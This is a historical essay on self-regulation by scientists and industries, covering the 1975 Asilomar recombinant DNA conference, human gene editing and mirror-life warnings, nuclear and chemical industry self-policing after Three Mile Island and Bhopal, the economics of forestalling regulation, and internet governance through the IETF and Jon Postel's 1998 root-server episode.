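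Baltimore also said the conference would not discuss altering human genes, which he thought would lead into complicated questions of right and wrong, or using the technique in biological weapons. The organisers asked speakers to say little about benefits. On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signatories, who included well-known bacterial geneticists, doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

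Even on safety, the biologists did not always have the relevant expertise. After a panel on plasmids presented a long and cautious set of rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause one. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, worried that the panel's proposals would become law. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

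Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, revived the stalled meeting by promoting biological containment. Until then the discussion had mostly concerned physical containment, meaning cabinets, filters and sealed rooms. Brenner urged his colleagues to design bacteria and carriers that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that any that escaped would soon die. The idea appealed to people who wanted to get back to work, and one group stayed up that night to design a safer virus.

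On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin explained how an injured person might sue them, including under strict liability, which can apply even to someone who has taken reasonable care. He added that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, the talks made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun, and the organisers spent the night writing a statement that they now thought had to be definitive. This is a clear but limited case of regulatory threat. Baltimore had announced on the first morning that there would be a statement, so the lawyers affected only how ready people were to accept it.

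The last session was hurried. The participants agreed by a large majority that work should resume with safeguards, then argued over details until lunch. Berg called a vote on the whole statement, though Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson. NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

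### Matching containment to risk

The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), followed in the spring. It set out the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and defined four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | When it applied | Main precautions |
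|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers could assess the hazards accurately and expected them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The experiment would create a new type of organism, but probably not one that caused much more disease or behaved very differently in nature | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
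| Moderate | The new organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, and weakened hosts and carriers |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, and rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

A researcher who wanted to copy unidentified fragments of monkey DNA in bacteria would need a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because Berg and his colleagues thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people. Frog DNA could be copied in a low-risk laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful.

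They admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", so they proposed to begin with strict standards and tighten or relax them as evidence came in. They also insisted that researchers test weakened organisms before relying on them. This approach was a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma, five years before he described it, because the rules would start when little was known and change as people learned more. It depended on someone doing the safety research, and they admitted in the statement that molecular biologists generally did not study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

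In June 1976 NIH issued its guidelines, which kept the four levels of physical containment and added three of biological containment. They prohibited the riskiest experiments and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. The government could now enforce rules that scientists had written for themselves, by withdrawing grants from researchers who broke them. The guidelines did not bind companies that funded their own research.

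### Cambridge, Congress and looser rules

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk work, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about it on the day the guidelines came out. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was hostile to the university and openly doubted the scientists' assurances. After a second hearing in July, the council asked for a three-month halt to the higher-risk experiments and later extended the halt. The city also appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA.

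The board heard scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, including a city committee to oversee it. The next month the council turned this into an ordinance that applied to private companies as well as universities. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance can hardly have driven the work away.

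Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the research in 1977, but none became law. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research, and Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend federal rules to private laboratories. Many biologists, including some who had supported the moratorium, lobbied against the stronger bills.

In 1977, a meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. NIH first substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it exempted most experiments. The record suggests that this was a response to new evidence, as the 1975 statement had recommended, more than regulatory capture, although the scientists who wanted looser rules also supplied the advice. Anderson and a British colleague had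 already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was a low risk, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to think about it properly. A slower meeting with more experts on infection might have spared researchers some of the restrictions of the next three years.

### Was Asilomar a success?

Berg argued in Nature in 2008 that the scientists had won the public's trust because those who raised the alarm had the most reason to keep quiet. He added that researchers had since done countless experiments without any reported harm. Others have taken the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a model. AI researchers went to the same conference centre in 2017 to write a set of principles, and the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause cited biologists' restraint as a precedent.

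The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. Fredrickson, who admired the conference, excluded it from the argument entirely because nobody at Asilomar could have known how the experiments would turn out. If recombinant DNA was never very dangerous, the absence of accidents is as consistent with Watson's view that the restrictions were needless as it is with Berg's view.

Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut's objection in *CRISPR Democracy* would hold even if the biologists had assessed every risk correctly. Once the organisers had defined the problem as the escape of dangerous organisms from laboratories, molecular biologists were the obvious people to solve it. The public then had little to contribute except fears, which the experts could calm. But a person might accept that a laboratory is safe and still object to companies owning living things, or to anyone altering the genes of a future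 child. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic modification, has republished part of a similar essay, written later for the 50th anniversary. The essay concedes that self-regulation may secure public acquiescence and scientific freedom for a while, but argues that in the long run it "has engendered reactive distrust".

Berg answered the complaint about the agenda by saying that changing human genes was still a distant prospect in 1975, and that the meeting had only a few days to deal with immediate risks in laboratories. His defenders can add that the scientists did not keep control for long. Within two years a federal agency, a city council and Congress had all taken up the subject. By then the Cambridge board had also shown that ordinary residents could master the evidence and reach a sensible decision fairly close to what the scientists had wanted.

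The critics can reply that the residents got their say only because a mayor started a dispute, and that by then the question had already been set. The Cambridge board was there to judge whether the research endangered public health, not whether the city wanted genetic engineering. The subjects that Baltimore had set aside came up again later, when there was no forum designed for them. By February 1990 NIH's recombinant DNA committee, which began with laboratory safety, was considering an extension of an experiment that put a foreign gene into cancer patients.

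The critics are right that the agenda was narrow, and Berg's reply explains that choice but doesn't remove its drawbacks. Their claim about distrust is harder to establish. Fredrickson himself writes of "half a decade of recriminations" after the meeting, but people might have been even angrier if the biologists had said nothing and Cambridge residents had learned about the experiments from a newspaper.

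### Gene editing and the limits of a promise

Editing human genes became a realistic prospect in about 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method for changing a chosen stretch of DNA. A person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on to their children. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. Baltimore chaired it, and Berg was also on the organising committee.

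The summit's organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The second condition addressed part of what Asilomar had left out. But they did not say how to measure such agreement, and they had no power to stop a scientist who went ahead without it.

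In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had a standard way to prevent him from passing it on at conception, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little benefit. He Jiankui had written his own code of ethics for embryo editing, which a journal published around the time of the announcement and later retracted. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had told him privately that they disapproved, but none alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

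The 1974 moratorium had not faced such a test, because it covered a few laboratories whose leaders knew each other, relied on the same funders and expected to resume work within a year. CRISPR was available to thousands of laboratories, and He Jiankui could raise money privately and recruit patients through a support network for people with HIV. He also seems to have expected fame, and colleagues' disapproval does little to deter someone who thinks they will change their minds once he succeeds.

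In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in Nature for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. Berg signed, as did two of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They asked governments to make the kind of pledge that scientists had made to each other in 1974. Each government would allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries, examined the justification openly and established that its own society broadly agreed. Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign, and some researchers feared that a moratorium would be hard to lift. Governments never made the joint pledge, though many already prohibited the practice under their own laws.

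### A warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body is slow to break them down. Nobody has made mirror life, which would be a whole organism, such as a bacterium, built from these reversed molecules.

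In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in Science against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Two of them explained the reasoning in Think Global Health the next year. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or clear a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to feed on it. A mirror bacterium that escaped could therefore spread through soil and water and keep causing fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants. Many steps in this argument rest on experiments with single molecules, because no mirror organism exists to study.

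Some of the people who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working on one and, Common Dreams reported, changed direction the year before the warning appeared. By 2025, two writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. Giving up one's own project is better evidence of conviction than signing a letter, but these researchers gave up less than it might seem. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and researchers could still study mirror molecules, which promised most of the practical benefits.

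Others had pointed out the danger earlier. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the National Academies in Washington, quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* that said mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life and that chemists should consider this before getting started. A magazine article made a similar point in 2010. Scientists kept pursuing a mirror cell despite both warnings, until a 300-page technical report backed by prominent biologists led them to change their plans.

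Brenner's solution from 1975 would not be enough here. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, which would help against accidents. But scientists writing in Think Global Health point out that a person with moderate training could probably remove this safeguard, so it would do little against a terrorist. They conclude that self-restraint among scientists has to lead to lasting public policy. Asilomar's organisers hoped that careful scientists could make the work safe, but these scientists doubt that anyone could make it secure and want to prevent the organism's creation.

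A conference at Asilomar in February 2025 marked the 50th anniversary of the original meeting there, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life. Several American funders have since said they will not pay for research aimed at creating it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's research funding agency has only added mirror biology to a list of topics open to misuse. The United Nations University reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wants a global forum to define "red lines".

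There is no agreement on where those lines should go. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a two-day workshop held the previous September, lists several candidates. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, suggested that the mirror ribosome might be one. Ribosomes assemble proteins in a cell, and a mirror version might help a mirror system reproduce itself. It would also be a convenient way to make mirror proteins for medicine, so a ban would make that work harder. Other participants thought that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism from working, or that it was too early to choose safety measures. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science adviser Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow prohibitions to a broad framework that tried to anticipate every danger.

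The question of who sets the agenda has also returned. Eleven of the people who wrote the warning formed the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, and it provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is drafting recommendations for governments. It also helped to pay for a meeting of more than 125 people in October 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) records that participants discussed how governance and public dialogue might develop alongside the science "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur". The fund has been open about its role, and the National Academies gave people who doubted the threat ample opportunity to make their case. Still, the scientists who raised the alarm are organising much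 of the discussion of what to do about it, as Berg did when he drew up his guest list.

They do have more time than he had. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) puts the technology perhaps ten to 30 years away. The guide, published in November, almost two years after the warning, is written for officials who may still need mirror life explained to them. *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, an October 2026 briefing from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, recommends discussing now where research should stop.

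## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: industries that policed themselves after disasters, from 1979

American nuclear operators and chemical companies began to police themselves only after accidents had damaged the reputation of their whole industries, whereas the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria spoke up before anyone had made one. Both industries' self-policing programmes still exist, and enough chemical companies stayed out of the chemical programme for economists to compare members with non-members.

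### Nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. The operators there recovered in time, but nobody passed on a clear warning.

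Before the end of the year, the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, share lessons and inspect plants. Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute. He describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. His title refers to the operators' dependence on each other, since an accident at the worst plant could lead to new rules for the best plants or close them. The operators were also tied financially, because federal law makes all reactor owners contribute if the damages from one accident exceed that plant's own insurance.

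INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Some members are INPO staff and others are on loan from other utilities, so a shift supervisor from one company may spend two weeks watching another company's crew work. The team discusses what it finds with the plant's managers, and INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the reports and grades from the public, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes but prevents outsiders from checking INPO's judgement.

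The grades matter because other chief executives see them. At a private meeting each year, INPO has shown utility heads every company's results by name, so an executive whose plant did badly had to sit among people whose businesses it endangered. A poor grade can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own to insure their plants against damage, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

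INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. Events at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggest how much INPO needed the NRC's backing. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives soon left.

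Rees explains convincingly how INPO put pressure on its members, but it is harder to say how much safer INPO made the plants. Nearly every operator joined at the start, so nobody can compare members with similar companies that stayed out. The government also became stricter at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts that the accident led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, until Congress turned against both in the 1990s. The threat of action by the regulator was also limited. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), published two years after Rees's book, the watchdog group POGO counted 76 important safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made, some of them years after the NRC had declared the issue resolved.

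### A chemical code without inspectors

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In the industry's own polls, people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish one company from another. A careful firm therefore could not protect its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes across American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe.

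The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Every member had to accept its ten principles and six codes of practice. Together the codes listed more than 100 practices, on subjects such as pollution, worker safety, transport and emergency planning with neighbours.

These codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association said it would remove members that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove,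 but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited how harshly the association could punish members.

### Did the members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions. They covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

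Of those firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, well known and heavily involved in chemicals, which makes sense because such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than similar firms. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme that does not screen its members attracts those with the most to hide.

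After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the norm for their branch. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, so they hesitated to say that membership made firms worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better. They also compared total emissions before and after the code began. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about two among members.

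Although members improved more slowly, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox attributed the drop mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to firms outside it. They also admit that members may have reported their emissions more fully than others did.

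A bigger difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if firms joined because they found it hardest to cut pollution and wanted help, and better than it was if they were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not directly affect its pollution. In an earlier version of the paper, they use Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey made Dow more likely to join, its plant in Louisiana would become a member for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Pollution at the Louisiana plant would then give a fairer test of the programme.

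Their published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one Dow plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. This seems doubtful for firms whose plants share engineers, though the researchers did run statistical checks on their instrumental variables. The earlier version used fewer plants and found an increase only in some calculations. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither research team found that the early programme reduced pollution.

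It may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution made firms more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. But a company that replaces old pipes to satisfy a pollution inspector may also prevent a leak, so the smaller figure seems safer to rely on.

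These results are compatible because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops its production, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. Members had good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checked, and much less reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

Inspection and expulsion might have changed that. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Nash of four trade association programmes, which used data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the others had not. Lenox presents expulsion as a likely explanation,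 not a proven one, and he is right to be cautious because four programmes in different industries differ in many other ways.

The chemical association eventually required independent certification of all participants, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), it also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so this doesn't show whether the new rules caused the reduction.

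### The arithmetic of forestalling a law

The threat of a law can be reason enough for companies to adopt a code, even if they don't believe in it. Suppose the firms in an industry think there is a 0.4 probability of a law that would cost them $100 million. They could adopt a code that costs $25 million and lowers the probability to 0.1. Without the code, their expected cost is 0.4 × $100 million, or $40 million. With it, their expected cost is $25 million + 0.1 × $100 million, or $35 million, so they adopt the code.

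If the probability of the law is only 0.2 without the code, doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 million. The code alone costs more than that, so the firms do not adopt it, even if it would remove the threat of the law. In general, a code is worthwhile for the industry if it costs less than the cost of the law times the reduction in the law's probability.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the threat of stricter regulation as coming from consumers. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter law. The firms then produce and sell their goods. By cutting some pollution voluntarily, firms can leave consumers with too little to gain from a campaign.

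This works only if organising is moderately expensive. If it costs too much, consumers pose no threat, so firms have no reason to act. If it costs very little, firms would have to clean up so thoroughly to keep consumers from organising that they would rather fight the law. Maxwell and colleagues also conclude that, under certain conditions, both sides do better than they would have after a political fight. Consumers get some reduction in pollution and save the cost of lobbying, though they might still get less protection than an ideal government would have given them.

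Maxwell and his co-authors tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals whose releases were unregulated. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the theory, because such groups make a law more likely. But the groups can also organise boycotts and sue companies, so the figures do not show that firms were responding specifically to the threat of legislation.

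The simple arithmetic treats an industry as one company, which leaves out free riding, in which a firm benefits from the others' efforts without contributing. Suppose the industry consists of ten equal firms, each of which would pay $2.5 million for the code and $10 million under the law. Suppose also that each firm that takes part lowers the law's probability by 0.03, so that all ten together lower it from 0.4 to 0.1.

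| Situation of one firm | Its cost for the code | Its expected cost from the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm adopts the code | 0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| All ten firms adopt it | $2.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| The other nine adopt it and this firm does not | 0 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |

All ten firms are better off with the code than without it, but each does best if it leaves the work to the other nine. If they all reason this way, no firm adopts the code and each faces the $4 million. Maxwell and colleagues partly account for this problem, and find that firms can forestall a law in more circumstances when they coordinate.

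By contrast, a firm so prominent that the code would collapse without it stays, because leaving would return the probability of the law to 0.4 and raise the firm's expected cost from $3.5 million to $4 million. Lenox thinks this is why large companies such as Dow and DuPont kept supporting Responsible Care while many smaller firms stayed outside. He also describes laggards that joined for the reputation and legal protection but made little effort. The calculation leaves them out too, because in it every firm that adopts the code spends the $25 million. Firms would prefer a $5 million code if it impressed legislators just as much.

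The calculation also doesn't show whether the code, which saves firms $5 million, prevents as much harm to the public as the law would have. It assumes that the probability of a law stays the same after the firms decide, but another Bhopal could make a law almost certain overnight, no matter how much the other companies had spent.

### Five conditions and six cases

The model suggests that self-governance depends on outside pressure. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Jia Yuan Loke compared historical cases to look for other conditions. Loke, then a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wanted to know whether AI companies might restrain themselves. The companies began making voluntary commitments at the White House two years later.

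Loke collected 20 possible cases and spent an hour or two on each. The scoring favoured cases that private actors had led with little government involvement, that concerned harm to other people, and that involved a technology. Seven seemed similar enough to AI development, and Loke dropped one of them for lack of information. The remaining six included Szilard's campaign and Asilomar, which Loke judged the most successful, as well as efforts by biology journals and by companies that make synthetic DNA. Five factors seemed to make self-governance more likely:

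- **A visible risk.** The physicists' effort gained support as the war made a German bomb seem more dangerous. An attempt in nanotechnology, where the danger was less obvious, failed.
- **A threat of regulation.** American laws passed after the anthrax attacks of 2001 probably encouraged biologists and DNA companies to act first. Loke found no such threat in Szilard's case.
- **A small field.** Szilard could contact many of the leading physicists himself, and four companies controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA.
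- **Support from gatekeepers.** Journals could hold back physics papers, and large drug companies used their buying power to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers.
- **Support from eminent scientists.** They did not have to be unanimous, as the votes against the Asilomar statement showed.

Each factor is plausible, and most match the detailed histories of the physicists and biologists. But six cases cannot show which factors matter. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the most successful cases had nearly all of them. Most of the cases also came from biology, so they may reflect the habits of one profession. Loke makes several of these points, calls the ratings highly subjective, and is wary of claiming that any factor caused the result.

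Another problem is that Loke asked what makes self-governance more likely to occur but studied only cases in which somebody had attempted it. Answering that question would also require studying small fields with obvious risks in which nobody tried. If there are many such fields, the five factors predict much less than they seem to. The factors are more useful as questions to ask about a new proposal than for forecasting whether it will succeed.

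INPO and Responsible Care were not among the six cases, so they offer a rough check on Loke's list of five factors. Both followed a notorious accident and faced a threat of regulation, and large companies backed both. The nuclear industry was much smaller and had a gatekeeper in its insurer, which fits the list. But the list concerns whether an effort starts and wins support, and Responsible Care did both without reducing its members' pollution. None of the factors covers what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Chemical companies graded themselves in the 1990s, whereas nuclear operators faced bad grades in front of their peers, higher insurance premiums and a regulator that could shut them down.

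## Internet engineers, cypherpunks and rules written in code, 1986 to 2016

Most of the world's computers came to follow rules that internet engineers wrote without an insurer or a regulator to back them. Many of these rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in January 1986 and writes technical standards that let equipment from different makers exchange data. The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists and argue over a draft. It cannot force a company to adopt a standard, but a company that ignores one may end up with products that no longer work with anyone else's. The engineers therefore had a much easier job getting companies to comply than the chemical industry had with Responsible Care, because a firm that ignored that program could still sell its chemicals.

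### Rough consensus and running code

In 1992 the engineers disagreed about who should make decisions. The Internet was running short of addresses, and a small senior committee, the Internet Architecture Board, proposed to solve this with technology from OSI, a rival family of standards that governments and official standards bodies favoured. Many IETF participants thought the board had bypassed them. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist and one of the Internet's early designers, addressed them that July with slides titled *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992). He noted that an open process lets everyone be heard while a closed one makes progress, but he rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". The board dropped its proposal and soon lost the power to approve standards.

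*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains what the slogan means in a meeting. The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y would be easier to program. Others answer that they already have plenty of working code similar to X, and that Y is untested. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered the objection and has good reason to accept the drawback, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum so they can gauge opinion without a count.

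Reasons are supposed to matter more than numbers. A hundred supporters do not outweigh five people who have found a serious flaw that nobody can answer, and a company cannot win by sending a hundred employees to say yes. Resnick also rules out horse-trading, in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because the group would then adopt two designs with known faults.

"Running code" means that working products count for more than theoretical designs. For many years, the IETF required two teams to independently build versions that worked together before a standard could move past the first of three levels. This gave engineers a test of their ideas that Szilard and the Asilomar biologists mostly lacked, because a protocol can fail in a laboratory without harming anyone.

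The procedure gives the chair a lot of power. Resnick accepts that a chair can get it wrong, which is why participants can appeal, and he wrote partly because he thought more and more groups were treating a hum as a vote. The procedure is better suited to technical questions, because engineers can often agree on whether a design will work but have no special way to settle who should benefit from it. The people a design affects may never have heard of the mailing list. In 2000 the IETF declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards, partly because it thought an international body was the wrong place to serve the laws of individual countries. The decision also had good technical grounds, since a built-in way to eavesdrop makes a system more complex and less secure. But police forces and legislatures had an interest in the decision too, and most of them took no part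 in the discussion.

### Jon Postel and the root servers

Although the IETF had rejected kings, the Internet still depended heavily on Jon Postel, who had begun keeping its lists of names and numbers as a graduate student and continued for nearly 30 years under American government contracts. His office became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). By the 1990s the most valuable list was the root zone, which records every top-level domain, such as .com or .org, and where computers can look up addresses within it. A company named Network Solutions ran the "A" root server, from which the other 12 root servers copied the zone. Under another government contract, it also had a monopoly on registering .com names, for which it charged $50 a year.

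Postel wanted competition, so in 1996 he proposed up to 150 new top-level domains. Other engineers heavily criticised the proposal, and a committee that IANA helped to organise then reduced the number to seven. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, records complaints that engineers had dominated the committee and that business had too little say. Unlike a technical standard, which can leave nearly everyone better off, a particular name can have only one owner, and companies with trademarks had begun to care who that was.

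On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the other root servers and asked them to copy the root zone from his machine instead of from Network Solutions. Eight servers switched, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. Users noticed nothing because the data were identical, but if the arrangement had lasted, Postel could have added new domains himself. Tech Monitor reported that he had told neither Network Solutions nor the government, which funded his office.

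Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on Internet policy, telephoned Postel and told him to undo the change. Magaziner later said he had warned Postel of possible criminal charges, though it is unclear what law Postel would have broken. John Gilmore, a programmer who sat with Postel on the board of the Internet Society, remembers the threat differently. In *Jon Postel's papers* (Gilmore, 2025), he writes that Postel was told he would never work on the Internet again. Gilmore is hardly a neutral witness, because he was also part of the consortium that had built a registry for the seven new domains and lost its chance to run them. Postel gave way, and on 3 February he told the operators that the "test" was complete.

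His colleagues still disagree about whether it was a test. In *Jon Postel's papers*, Carpenter (2025) agrees with another engineer's recollection that Postel wanted to show how easily the root could move if operators trusted the person asking, and adds that Postel was not a man for power plays. In *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, Simon (2002) reproduces the emails and points out that the first one does not mention a test. It describes "a small step" towards a time when IANA would edit and publish the root directly. Simon also has a taped interview in which Magaziner says that Postel suggested the word "test" during their call, to save face. The emails support Simon's view that the act was political, although Postel may well have had no personal ambition. He had spent years trying to get the new domains through committees. Less than a year earlier, IANA had denied having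 any authority over Network Solutions when a company sued to have its own domains added.

Two days after Postel's email, the government published its own plan for managing names. In the final version, published in June, it said that "individuals that are not formally accountable to the Internet community" could no longer decide when to add domains, and it invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to take over. Postel and his lawyer set up the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), drafting its bylaws and finding its first board largely in private. Postel was to be its chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October, just before ICANN was ready.

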